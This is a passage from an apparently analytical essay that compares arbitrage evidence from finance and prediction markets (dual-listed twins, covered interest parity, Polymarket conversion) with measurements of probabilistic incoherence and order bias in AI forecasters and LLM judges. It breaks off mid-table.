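Lamont and Thaler looked for every similar case between 1996 and 2000 and found 18. The implied value was clearly negative in six, doubtful in three and positive in nine. They warn against treating one in three as the usual rate of mispricing. Companies may choose to sell part of a subsidiary when its shares are overpriced, and all six clear cases were technology companies, five of them from the months around the peak of the internet boom. On the other hand, the test detects only gross errors. It would miss a business worth \$50 a share that the market implicitly prices at \$5. The cases show that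 a blatant and widely known contradiction can last for months, but they can't be used to estimate how often one arises.

### Twin companies

Royal Dutch and Shell agreed in 1907 to run their businesses as one enterprise but keep separate shareholders and stock exchange listings. They split the cash flows in fixed proportions, so their share prices should have stayed in a fixed ratio. *The Risk and Return of Arbitrage in Dual-Listed Companies* (De Jong, Rosenthal and van Dijk, 2009) examined this pair and 11 others between 1980 and 2002. Royal Dutch's share price was on average about 10% away from the correct ratio to Shell's, and ranged from about 30% too low to 22% too high. The average gap in the other pairs was between 4% and 12%.

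The price gaps moved with the stock markets where the shares traded. *The Characteristics and Trading Behaviour of Dual-Listed Companies* (2003), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, recounts Froot and Dabora's finding that when New York share prices rose relative to British ones, Royal Dutch, which traded more in New York, rose relative to Shell, which traded more in London. De Jong and colleagues found similar patterns with local markets in all 12 pairs. A 1% rise in the Dutch market went with a rise of about 0.35% in Royal Dutch relative to Shell, and a 1% rise in the British market went with a relative fall of about 0.5%. *How are Stock Prices Affected by the Location of Trade?* (Froot and Dabora, 1998) tested explanations based on voting rights, currencies, dividend dates and taxes. Only differences in investors' taxes could explain any of the facts, and they could not explain all of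 them.

Short-selling costs were probably a minor obstacle for most of these pairs, because the companies were large and their shares were heavily traded and fairly easy to borrow. But a trader could not exchange a Royal Dutch share for Shell shares, and there was no date by which the prices had to agree. The gap could therefore widen before it narrowed, as it did for Unilever, another Anglo-Dutch pair. Unilever's Dutch shares were about 10% too cheap relative to the British ones in January 1980 and 32% too cheap by August 1981, and the gap did not shrink to 5% until May 1983. A trader who put down \$100 in January 1980 to buy \$100 of the Dutch shares and short \$100 of the British ones would eventually have been right that the gap would narrow. But if only one price had moved, the trader would have lost between a quarter and a third of the deposit by August 1981.

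De Jong and colleagues simulated a trader who bought the cheaper twin and shorted the other whenever the price gap passed 10%, then closed the position when the gap fell below 5%. The results after trading costs depended heavily on how long the trader could wait.

| Longest holding time | Positions | Closed at a loss | Average return per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 288 | 140 (49%) | 0.43% |
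| Three months | 184 | 57 (31%) | 1.06% |
| One year | 127 | 11 (9%) | 1.18% |
| No limit | 112 | 0 | 1.24% |

With no time limit, the trader never lost, but one position stayed open for about five years. In a version that traded on smaller gaps, one position took almost nine years. Margin calls forced the trader to sell part of the holding in 10 of the 112 positions with no time limit. With a one-year limit, the strategy earned about 9% a year more than standard measures of risk would justify. Although each position was a hedge, the strategy's returns were more volatile than the American stock market's, with a yearly standard deviation of 31% against 23%.

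The models disagree about large mispricings, and the simulations also give some support to Abreu and Brunnermeier's. Opening a position when the gap reached 18% and closing it at 10% earned almost 15% a year above the risk benchmark, which suggests that prices move back faster when they are further apart. However, the strategy produced only 24 positions, and Unilever's gap went well past 18% before it began to narrow.

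Six of the companies later announced that they would merge their two kinds of share into one. At the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, a gap of 9% fell to 0.1% in a single day. At the insurer Zurich, 8% fell to 0.3% in two days. The gap at the engineering company ABB only halved, from 12% to about 6%, but one group of its shareholders was due an extra payment. De Jong and colleagues take this as evidence that arbitrageurs had stayed away because they didn't know how long they would have to wait. But a merger also ends any lasting difference between the two shares, such as their tax treatment, so the gaps may have closed for that reason instead. Taxes seem unlikely to be the main cause, though, because tax rules seldom change, while in 10 of the 12 pairs each twin was at times the more expensive one.

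Most price identities of this kind hold much more closely. Many companies list the same share in two countries, and traders can usually convert one version into the other almost at once. De Jong and colleagues cite evidence that such prices typically differ by less than 1%. The twins' shares were equally close claims on a single business, so their larger price gaps appear to come mostly from traders being unable to convert one share into the other and complete the trade immediately.

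### Claims that are almost the same

Some well-known price gaps are weaker evidence because they involve claims that differ slightly. A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of shares, and its own shares trade on an exchange, but investors cannot exchange those shares with the fund for their part of the portfolio. Lamont and Thaler note that these funds often trade at substantial discounts or premiums to their portfolios. A trader can buy a discounted fund and short its portfolio, but the discount may widen, and it may never close unless the fund has a liquidation date.

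Fees complicate the comparison. If a fund pays 4% of its assets to shareholders and 1% to its managers every year for ever, the shareholders receive only four fifths of the value, so a 20% discount is correct unless the managers earn their fee by picking good shares. Similar doubts apply to government bonds. Gromb and Vayanos report that newly issued bonds can cost significantly more than older ones with almost identical payments, but buyers may pay extra for a bond that is easier to sell.

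The mining company Rio Tinto, which has twin shares in London and Sydney, is a current example. Its average gap of about 4% was the smallest in de Jong and colleagues' sample, but in May 2025, WMBD Radio reported that the Australian shares were trading about 25% above the London ones, partly because of tax advantages for Australian shareholders. According to Rio Tinto's *Dual-listed companies structure*, the arrangement lets it reserve "franked" dividends for Australian tax residents. These carry a credit for tax the company has already paid. At Australia's company tax rate of 30%, a dividend of 70 cents can carry a credit of 30 cents, so it is worth up to 43% more to a resident who can use the whole credit.

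A 25% premium could therefore be reasonable for some buyers. But Australia already had these credits when the average gap was 4%, so the credits alone do not explain why the gap grew.

Palliser Capital, an investor, tried to force a correction by means other than trading. It asked shareholders to support unifying Rio Tinto's two companies, which it said could be worth \$28 billion to holders of the London shares. BHP, a larger rival, had already given up its own dual structure under pressure from activist investors, according to Mining Weekly's *Palliser urges Rio Tinto to pursue unification of dual-listed structure* (2025). Rio Tinto kept its structure, and its *Total Voting Rights* (2026) still lists both kinds of share on 30 November 2026.

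### Interest rates and currencies

Covered interest parity links interest rates in two currencies. An investor with a dollar can lend it for a year at the dollar rate $y^{\$}$. Alternatively, the investor can change the dollar into yen at today's exchange rate $S$ (in yen per dollar), lend the yen at the yen rate $y$, and agree today to change the proceeds back in a year at a forward rate $F$. If both loans are safe, the two routes should pay the same:

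$$1 + y^{\$} = (1 + y)\,\frac{S}{F}.$$

If the dollar interest rate is 1%, the yen rate is zero and a dollar costs 100 yen today, the forward rate should be about 99.01 yen. At a forward rate of 98.81, a trader could borrow dollars at 1%, convert them to yen and lock in the rate for converting back. That would earn 1.2%, leaving the trader 0.2% without currency risk.

Gaps of this kind were usually tiny and short-lived before the 2008 financial crisis. Du, Tepper and Verdelhan, in *Deviations from Covered Interest Rate Parity*, found that between 2010 and 2016 the gaps averaged 0.24 percentage points a year for three-month loans between banks in ten major currencies, and 0.27 points for five-year loans. The gap for five-year yen loans reached about 0.9 points at the end of 2015. Daily turnover in the currency contracts behind these trades was about \$3 trillion, so thin trading did not cause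 the gaps.

Lending between banks carries some risk, and differences in that risk could explain part of the gaps. Augustin, Chernov and colleagues (2019), in *The term structure of covered interest rate parity violations*, calculate that a benchmark allowing for this risk accounts for about two thirds of the alleged deviations. Du and colleagues anticipated the objection and repeated their tests with collateralised loans, and with bonds in several currencies that the German government guarantees. In a 2017 presentation, they reported that the average profit on one-week collateralised trades between 2009 and 2016, after most trading costs, ranged from 0.12 points a year for the euro to 0.19 for the Danish krone. The yen trade was profitable on 93% of days. These gaps are smaller than some of the headline figures, but they are hard to attribute to default risk.

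The Shleifer-Vishny model does not fit these trades well, because a one-week position leaves little time for the mispricing to get worse. The main obstacle seems to be the capital that banks must hold against everything on their books, including safe trades. In an example from Du and colleagues, a bank that holds capital equal to 6% of the trade and wants to earn 10% a year on that capital needs a gap of at least 0.6 percentage points a year. On a \$1 billion trade lasting one week, that is about \$115,000, while the average yen profit of 0.178 points a year comes to about \$34,000.

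The way these gaps change around the dates when banks report their balance sheets supports this explanation. A one-month contract appears in a quarter-end report only if the bank signs it in the last month of the quarter, and a one-week contract only if the bank signs it in the last week. Du and colleagues found that the one-month gap widens exactly one month before the quarter ends, and the one-week gap exactly one week before. Three-month contracts appear in a report whenever the bank signs them, and their gaps show no such jump. A general shortage of money at the end of the quarter would not explain this timing as well.

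The gaps outlasted the period that Du and colleagues studied. Borner and Sorg (2026), in *CIP violations as functional components of the dynamic cross-currency basis curve*, describe a persistent failure of parity between the dollar and the Swiss franc, although the distortion around reporting dates has weakened since 2022, which they link to recent changes in regulation. Shin (2026), in *A Three-Variable Benchmark for Post-GFC Covered Interest Parity Deviations*, studied a version of parity based on government bonds, using data up to June 2025. In that study, three public measures (American financial conditions, the strength of the dollar, and the difference between long and short American interest rates) account for about 64% of the movement in the gaps over time. The gaps generally rise when financial conditions tighten, which is consistent with arbitrageurs being short of capital. But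 investors may also value American government bonds for their safety, so these gaps are not pure arbitrage profits.

Banking regulations don't apply to AI agents, so the size of the currency gaps doesn't indicate how large the contradictions left by AI agents would be. The more general lesson is that a relationship that had held for decades weakened when correcting gaps became more expensive. Du and colleagues estimate that the capital a bank needed for a five-year parity trade rose from about 0.5% of the trade's size in 2000 to almost 4.5% in 2015. For a bank that wants a 10% return on its capital, the smallest gap worth trading rose from 0.05 to 0.45 percentage points.

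### Patterns in returns that fade after publication

Far more studies of mispricing examine patterns in returns than broken identities, partly because few assets have close equivalents whose prices can be compared. One pattern in Gromb and Vayanos's survey involves mutual funds that have to sell shares because their investors are leaving. The shares most exposed to such sales had abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what a model predicts, of -7.9% over two quarters and 6.1% over the following year. These figures suggest that forced sales push prices too low, but someone who trusts a different model can argue that the shares had become riskier. Gromb and Vayanos find that implausible, and they are probably right, but added risk cannot explain a company's implied value of minus \$22 billion.

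Many return patterns also weaken once they are well known. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Returns from trading on these predictors were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop gives an upper limit on how much of the original result was a statistical accident. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to traders who learned about the patterns from the research. Their results are good evidence that arbitrage works, though 42% of the original returns remained after publication.

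Publicity did much less to narrow the price gaps between twin shares. Rosenthal and Young described the mispricing of Royal Dutch and Shell in an academic journal in 1990, and it became a standard textbook example. But De Jong and colleagues found little sign that gaps were smaller in pairs formed later. The Brambles twins began trading in August 2001, and their prices were on average 11% apart in the first 14 months.

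## The record of prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A ticket that costs 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. These markets are the closest human counterpart to a group of AI evaluators, because the prices are probability judgments and anyone can check whether they are consistent. For example, exactly one candidate wins an election, so the prices of one ticket on each candidate should add up to a dollar.

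A prediction market's price is only an approximate probability. Page and Clemen (2013) cite earlier work showing that the price is close to traders' average belief if the traders are not very averse to risk. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on the American exchange Kalshi. They found that prices are informative, but that cheap contracts win far less often than buyers need to break even. Prices with this bias can still be coherent.

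### Contradictions that the exchange removes

Polymarket, a large blockchain-based prediction market, sells a YES ticket and a NO ticket on each outcome. *The Anatomy of Polymarket* (Tsang and Yang, 2026) describes how it keeps the two prices adding up to about a dollar. Anyone can pay a dollar for a new pair of tickets or return a pair for a dollar. If a pair sells for \$1.02, a trader can create one and sell it for an immediate profit of two cents. If a pair costs 98 cents, the trader can buy one and return it for the same profit.

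Traders rarely get the chance, because Polymarket keeps a single list of offers for both tickets. An offer to buy YES at 40 cents also appears as an offer to sell NO at 60 cents. In *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026) reconstructed the YES and NO lists from 308 million messages sent over seven days. The lists were exact mirror images except for 20 isolated mismatches, which seem to come from faults in the data feed.

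Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for such contradictions in 3,042 markets on 173 American basketball games. They found 37, but 30 came after the game had ended, when most traders had withdrawn their offers and only stale ones remained. The other seven lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. A trader who put up to \$100 into each of the seven would have made \$210 in total. Cheng and colleagues recorded prices only every four or five seconds, so they missed most shorter contradictions, but faults in the data feed may account for some of the seven. Either way, a claim and its negation almost never have contradictory prices on this exchange.

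### An identity that traders can enforce in one direction

When an event has more than two outcomes, Polymarket keeps a separate list of offers for each one, and nothing automatically makes the YES prices add up to a dollar. Gebele and colleagues explain how these prices are related using an example with three outcomes, A, B and C, exactly one of which will happen. The table shows what each ticket pays in dollars.

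| What happens | NO on A | NO on B | Both NO tickets | One dollar plus YES on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two NO tickets always pay the same as a dollar in cash plus a YES ticket on C. More generally, if $S$ is a set of $k$ outcomes, and $N_i$ and $Y_i$ are the payments from NO and YES tickets on outcome $i$, then

$$\sum_{i \in S} N_i \;=\; (k-1) + \sum_{j \notin S} Y_j.$$

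Since November 2023, Polymarket has had a tool called the NegRisk Adapter, which lets a trader exchange the tickets on the left for the cash and tickets on the right at any time before settlement. Polymarket has no tool for the reverse exchange.

Suppose that buyers offer 40 cents for YES on A, 35 cents for YES on B and 28 cents for YES on C, a total of \$1.03. Because the lists mirror each other, a trader can buy NO on A for 60 cents and NO on B for 65 cents, or \$1.25 for both. The tool converts them into a dollar and a YES ticket on C, which the trader sells for 28 cents. The trader makes three cents and can immediately reuse the money.

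Now suppose that sellers ask 40, 35 and 22 cents for the YES tickets on A, B and C, a total of 97 cents. The trader would profit by exchanging a dollar and a YES ticket on C, which together cost \$1.22, for NO tickets on A and B, which sell for \$1.25. Polymarket does not allow this exchange. The trader can still buy all three YES tickets for 97 cents, but must wait until settlement to collect the \$1 payout.

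In general, the conversion tool helps traders correct YES prices that add up to more than a dollar, but not those that add up to less. Gebele and colleagues distinguish an identity that holds when tickets pay out from one that the exchange lets traders enforce beforehand. De Finetti's theorem concerns only the payouts, so both examples allow a Dutch book. But only conversion returns the trader's money in time to correct the next price.

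### Violations, durations and profits

Gebele and colleagues reconstructed the offers on Polymarket for a sample of hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026. They counted the unbroken periods in which prices violated the identity by more than the trading fees, and found 2,098 on the side without a conversion tool and 36 on the side with one. In an older sample, from before the tool existed, the two sides had similar numbers.

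Gebele and colleagues analyzed the durations of 624 episodes from the same sampled hours. Of these, 366 were open near both the start and the end of the hour, so they lasted at least 50 minutes, but the analysis does not divide them by side. The researchers could time the other 258 exactly. The median duration was 16 seconds for the 253 episodes without a conversion tool and 8 seconds for the five with one. Five episodes are too few to show that the tool shortens violations.

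Gebele and colleagues do not explain why this analysis has 624 episodes when the first count has 2,134. Part of the difference may come from episodes cut off at only one end of the hour, which fit neither duration group. Gebele and colleagues also treat each sampled hour separately, so a violation that lasted all day could count as several episodes. This makes the totals a poor guide to how many separate mispricings occurred. The imbalance between the sides looks more reliable because it is similar in both analyses, at about 58 to 1 in the first count and 51 to 1 among the episodes with exact durations.

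The profit data cover 259 million trades up to the end of 2025 and the smaller sample from before the tool existed. Traders made an estimated \$1.086 million through conversion and \$32,283 by buying complete sets of tickets and holding them until settlement. Complete YES sets have earned only \$14,199 since Polymarket began using lists of offers. The price data and the profit data cover different periods, but together they suggest that traders mostly ignore contradictions they could profit from only by waiting until settlement.

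Competition for the conversion profits seems to have been strong, since the median profit per conversion fell from about a dollar before August 2024 to about eight cents by early 2026. The total profit is only an estimate. Converting complete NO sets into cash produced 19% of it, and much of the rest depends on how Gebele and colleagues valued the YES tickets that traders received. They excluded 75 conversions that three accounts made within seven minutes in December 2025, which looked like transfers between related accounts. Including them would have raised the total by about a third.

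### Why the evidence is suggestive

The comparison between the two sides is fairly strong because it covers the same markets during the same hours. But the sides may differ in other ways, such as how willing traders are to buy and to sell. Rothschild and Pennock (2014), in *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets*, also found an imbalance on older exchanges, but there the total price of a complete set tended to exceed a dollar, whereas most violations on Polymarket are below a dollar. A tool that removes only the high totals could produce this reversal, although the exchanges also differ in many other ways.

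The comparison with Polymarket's own past is weaker, because in the older sample an automated market maker set the prices and trading was much lighter. The profit data also end before the detailed price data begin, so Gebele and colleagues cannot check whether conversions ended particular episodes. They therefore say only that their results are consistent with an effect of the tool.

A better test would be to introduce the reverse tool for some events, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Gebele and colleagues have built a prototype that needs about 10% more computation than the existing tool for an event with five outcomes, and less than 1% more for one with 196. But Polymarket would first have to finalize the list of outcomes for each event, because some events include placeholders for unnamed outcomes. A NO ticket on a placeholder that cannot win is worth a dollar, so a tool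 that gave out such tickets would create money from nothing.

### The cost of waiting for settlement

Suppose that YES tickets on every outcome cost 98 cents in total and the event settles in six months. A trader who buys the set is sure to receive a dollar, so the yearly return is

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.98}\right)^{2} - 1 \approx 4.1\%.$$

This offers almost nothing to a trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. The same purchase returns about 27% a year if settlement is one month away, and 1% a year if it is two years away. The trader pays the full price at the start, so a margin call can't force an early sale, as it could for the arbitrageur in London and Frankfurt. The main cost is that the money is tied up until settlement.

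*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates this cost from tickets that were almost certain to pay. In a Polymarket market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, a NO ticket cost about 96 cents for months. A buyer would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. The paper treats a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for the wait. Across many such tickets, the discount corresponds to an average return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the estimation method.

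The longer these tickets have until settlement, the further their prices are below their eventual payouts. The discount accounts for 48% to 88% of this pattern. Some tickets may have been less certain than they seemed, which would make the estimated discount too large.

This makes incoherence harder to measure. De Finetti's definition ignores time, so a set of YES tickets that costs 98 cents and pays a dollar is a Dutch book even if the two-cent difference is only interest. The count of 2,098 episodes adjusts for fees but not for interest, so some of those episodes may involve no mistaken beliefs. Interest matters more when the payout is further away. If traders require 4% a year, a certain dollar in ten years is worth 68 cents today.

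Conversion reduces the amount of money tied up until an event is settled. Suppose an event has five possible outcomes and four have become practically impossible. A trader can convert NO tickets on those four into three dollars and a YES ticket on the fifth. If that YES ticket sells for 96 cents because the buyer has to wait for the dollar, the four NO tickets are worth \$3.96, or 99 cents each. Without conversion, each would be worth 96 cents. As expected, near-certain tickets in convertible events usually cost closer to a dollar when there are more outcomes.

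An exchange can also pay interest on traders' tied-up money, as Kalshi does. Tickets on near-certain outcomes cost closer to a dollar there than in Polymarket's ordinary markets. This fits the explanation, but the two exchanges also differ in their users, fees and rules.

### Why estimates of arbitrage differ a hundredfold

Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, estimate that traders made about \$40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in markets that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Gebele and colleagues, who define arbitrage very differently, get \$291,424 for the same period.

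| | Saguillo and colleagues | Gebele and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on a single outcome | Included (\$10.6 million) | Excluded |
| Time allowed for assembling the tickets | About an hour | About ten seconds before a conversion, or ten minutes for a complete set |
| Very unlikely outcomes | The trader may leave them out | A complete set must include them |
| Estimated profit | \$39.6 million | \$291,424 |

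The longer time limit includes profits that do not come from contradictory prices. For example, a trader buys YES at 40 cents. Half an hour later, news has raised YES to 55 cents, and the trader buys NO at 45 cents. The trader has paid 85 cents for a guaranteed dollar. The 15-cent profit looks like arbitrage, but it came from a risky bet that turned out well, since the prices of YES and NO added up to a dollar throughout.

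Saguillo and colleagues attribute about \$29 million to trades across different outcomes of the same event. This figure leaves out trades of YES and NO on a single outcome, but it is still 100 times the narrower estimate by Gebele and colleagues. Saguillo and colleagues allow incomplete sets, so they count some profits that were likely but not guaranteed. Gebele and colleagues probably undercount, since a trader may sensibly skip an outcome with almost no chance or take 20 minutes to complete a set. Their figure is still the better guide to how much traders earned from contradictions alone.

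### Contradictions between separate markets

Cheng and colleagues found far more contradictions between related basketball markets than within single ones. A team that wins by at least two points has also won the game, so a ticket on a win by two or more should never cost more than a ticket on a win. When it does, a trader can buy "the team wins" and "the team does not win by two or more" for less than a dollar in total, and at least one of the two tickets always pays a dollar.

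There were 290 such episodes, mostly near the end of a game, and they lasted a median of 16 seconds. The typical return was about 1%. In 77% of the episodes, too few tickets were on offer for a trader to spend even \$100. A trader limited to \$100 per episode would have earned \$560 in total, or less than \$2 each time. Even a modest cost of finding and placing the bets would have made many of these contradictions unprofitable to correct.

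Contradictions between exchanges last much longer. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026), Gebele and Matthes matched related questions among 102,275 events on ten exchanges. About 6% of the events had a counterpart on another exchange, and prices typically differed by 2% to 4% after trading costs, even in busy markets. A trader cannot cancel a ticket from one exchange against one from another, so both positions usually tie up money until settlement.

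Questions that look the same may also have different answers. Kalshi settles a market on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, while Polymarket uses LaGuardia Airport readings for a similar market. In the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket paid on Donald Trump's victory when the major news networks declared it, while Kalshi's market depended on the inauguration. Gebele and Matthes found that the two markets' prices differed by about three cents on average before election night, and at times by as much as seven.

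Polymarket's price was usually higher. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average difference of 2.4 percentage points after Kalshi opened its market in October. To profit from this gap, a trader had to bet on Trump at Kalshi and against him at Polymarket. The profit was not guaranteed, because the trader would have lost both bets in the unlikely event that the declared winner never took office. One trader had reportedly built a position of more than \$30 million on Trump at Polymarket, which may have raised the price there.

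A larger gap appeared in the 2012 election between contracts that Rothschild and Pennock consider identical for practical purposes. On 3 October, a contract on Mitt Romney cost 19.6 cents on the British exchange Betfair, while buyers on the Irish exchange Intrade were offering 29.8 cents. Over several months, Rothschild and Pennock repeatedly found opportunities to profit by 1% to 5% after costs. They placed more than \$3,000 of trades to check that the prices were real. New buyers and sellers appeared during these trades, and the pair estimate that arbitrageurs could have made about ten times as much as the visible offers suggested.

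Even so, the opportunity was probably worth only tens of thousands of dollars, which Rothschild and Pennock think was too little to interest large investors. Small investors faced higher costs and the risk that an exchange would fail to pay. There was also evidence that one large trader was keeping the price gap from closing on one of the exchanges, apparently without trying to maximise profit there. This trader played much the same role as the noise traders in the model of De Long and colleagues.

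Waiting for settlement cannot explain all of these gaps. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Opportunities for arbitrage peaked in the final two weeks, when the wait was shortest. Within Polymarket's own presidential market, by contrast, Tsang and Yang found that as trading grew over ten months, prices became more consistent and the effect of an order of a given size on the price fell about fiftyfold. More trading seems to help most where the exchange makes contradictions easy to correct.

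Rothschild and Pennock recommend that exchanges themselves enforce the logical relations between prices. The sponsor of a market among AI agents could do the same. In 2012, a ticket on a candidate sometimes cost more than a ticket on the candidate's party, although the candidate could not win unless the party did. A computer could rule out such prices, and traders could then earn money by supplying information instead of correcting arithmetic. Rothschild and Pennock expect these checks to be fast for hundreds or thousands of mutually exclusive outcomes, but to need approximations for a market on every combination of state results.

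## Measurements of incoherence in single AI evaluators

Researchers can test a language model for contradictions by asking it about related events and comparing the answers. The results indicate how much incoherence a panel, debate or market would have to remove. They also show whether incoherence can be reduced more simply, by asking one model the same question several times and combining its answers.

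### Fourteen questions about one stock

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar published a large test of this kind. They drew 100 stock-days, each one stock on one trading day between August and December 2025. For each, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a fall of more than one standard deviation, a smaller fall, a rise of less than one standard deviation, and a larger rise. These ranges combine into 14 events, such as "any fall" or "anything but a large rise". The model estimated the probability of each event in a separate session, as it would if 14 users had each asked one question.

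GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15 models. A bettor could guarantee a profit against its answers, averaging about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. The profit was at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least one cent on six. Rounding does not explain these profits, because the models reported four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can create a profit of at most 0.005 cents.

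Against Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model, the average profit was almost 20 cents, about a hundred times as much. Making its 14 probabilities coherent would typically require moving at least one of them by about 20 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for GPT-OSS-120B. The other 13 models, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell between these two.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could reliably tell 101 apart by their incoherence, but only 32 by their accuracy. The task probably explains part of this contrast, because nobody can predict a stock's next-day return very well. If returns followed a normal distribution and were completely unpredictable, a forecaster who always stated the correct frequencies would score about 0.205. Models might differ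 more in accuracy on questions where knowledge helps.

### Linked questions and irrelevant remarks

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, partly because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. In one experiment, they showed the model two stocks and added 16 joint events, such as a large rise in the first stock together with a small fall in the second. This raised the guaranteed profit by 0.24 cents per dollar, an increase larger than the model's average on the original 14 questions.

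A longer list of events can only raise the profit, so they also compared lists of equal length. Each list had four events about one stock and four joint events. In the "linked" lists, the four joint events together made up one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. The other lists lacked this connection. The linked lists allowed 0.10 cents more profit per dollar, and 0.21 cents more in a version that linked two days instead of two stocks. A test with only simple questions may therefore make an evaluator look more coherent than it is.

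Irrelevant remarks also raised incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. The researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a mention of having had coffee or of a phone battery at 70%. Most of the seven notes had a clear effect. The largest effects came from a note expressing optimism and from one in which the requester admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The same gut feeling accompanied all 14 questions, so if the model moves its answers for both an event and its complement towards 70%, they will add up to more than 100%.

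Useful information did not always make the model's answers more coherent. A summary of how often past returns had fallen in each range did, but incoherence rose sharply when the researchers instead told the model to count these frequencies itself and then apply its judgment. A news headline about the company also raised incoherence considerably, possibly because the model weighed the headline differently in each session.

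### Asking again and asking together

Repeating a question removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation miss 100% by a fixed amount $s$, plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. After averaging $n$ independent answers to each question, the typical size of the gap is

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

If a model's error is entirely random, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, averaging five answers reduces that standard deviation to 2.2 points. Averaging does not reduce a constant error of five points, however many answers are included.

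Averaging five answers reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence only a little, because 95% of its answers stayed the same every time the question was repeated. Most of its incoherence was therefore systematic. An overseer who sees the same figure five times might take it as reliable, but a remark about coffee can shift the model's answers more than repeating the question does.

Asking about all 14 events in one session removed almost all of the incoherence. However, this requires the overseer to know in advance which questions are related, and most users ask only one question. Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to think through related events before they answer a single question.

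A coherent list also doesn't show that the model had a settled view beforehand. It may have generated a few figures and calculated the rest to match. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense.

### Consistency checks on forecasts of real events

Paleka and colleagues published the main earlier study in December 2024. They built on 2023 work by Fluri and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave contradictory answers to simple forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues extended the testing to ten logical rules and measured each violation by the profit it would allow in a logarithmic market. They took questions from two forecasting sites and generated others from news articles, all about events in mid-2024.

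A set of answers failed a check if betting against it could earn at least as much as betting against probabilities of 50% for a claim and 60% for its negation. The table shows the failure rates of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on four of the checks.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | 58% | 52% |
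| Two wordings of a question get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| A claim is no more likely than anything it implies | 27% | 18% |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 41% | 66% |

Near even odds, the threshold for failure equals a profit of about five cents per dollar on Andrews and Sarkar's measure. On that scale, o1-mini contradicted itself far more than GPT-OSS-120B did in the stock experiment. Progress between the two models may explain only part of the difference, because a model can base its answers about a stock on 60 past returns, while questions about politics or technology come with no such list.

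Later work has tested models on complete sets of events, as in the stock experiment, rather than on selected rules. It has also tried to reduce incoherence, and Andrews and Sarkar cite proposals by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) and Matta and colleagues (2026) for making models less vulnerable to Dutch books and similar exploitation.

### Verdicts that depend on the order of the answers

Many AI evaluators choose the better of two answers instead of stating probabilities. Reversing the order of the answers cannot change which one is better, so an evaluator that picks a different answer after the reversal is wrong at least once.

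In December 2025, Feng, Wang and colleagues tested 13 judges on 650 questions with six answers each (*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*). When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 7% of pairs after the order of the two answers was swapped. When one model had written all six answers, the rate rose to 25%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the rates were 22% and 57%. Human judges were inconsistent on 15% and 33% of pairs, but these figures include ordinary disagreement because different people judged each order.

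The inconsistency rates of two Qwen3 judges hardly changed over ten complete runs of the test. Having a judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise shift their criteria from one pair to the next.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) reported systematic order effects in four judges that compared summaries of 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. The researchers kept the summaries to similar lengths because judges tend to prefer longer ones. When the judges had to choose a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed the verdict on 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest rate, and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest.

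The direction of the bias depended on the prompt's layout. With the article above the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first on 52% of pairs and whichever came second on 1%. With the article below, it chose the first on 7% and the second on 26%. The judges favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout. Repeating the same prompt would only reproduce this preference. Asking in both orders reveals it, but leaves the overseer without a clear winner for many pairs.

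### How often preferences form cycles

Studies of preference cycles seem to disagree widely, mostly because researchers count different things. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked for any contradiction within a group of answers. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) counted cycles among individual triples of summaries. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had judges compare school texts and student essays, and separated true cycles from contradictions that involve ties.

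| Study | Judges | What counts as a violation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
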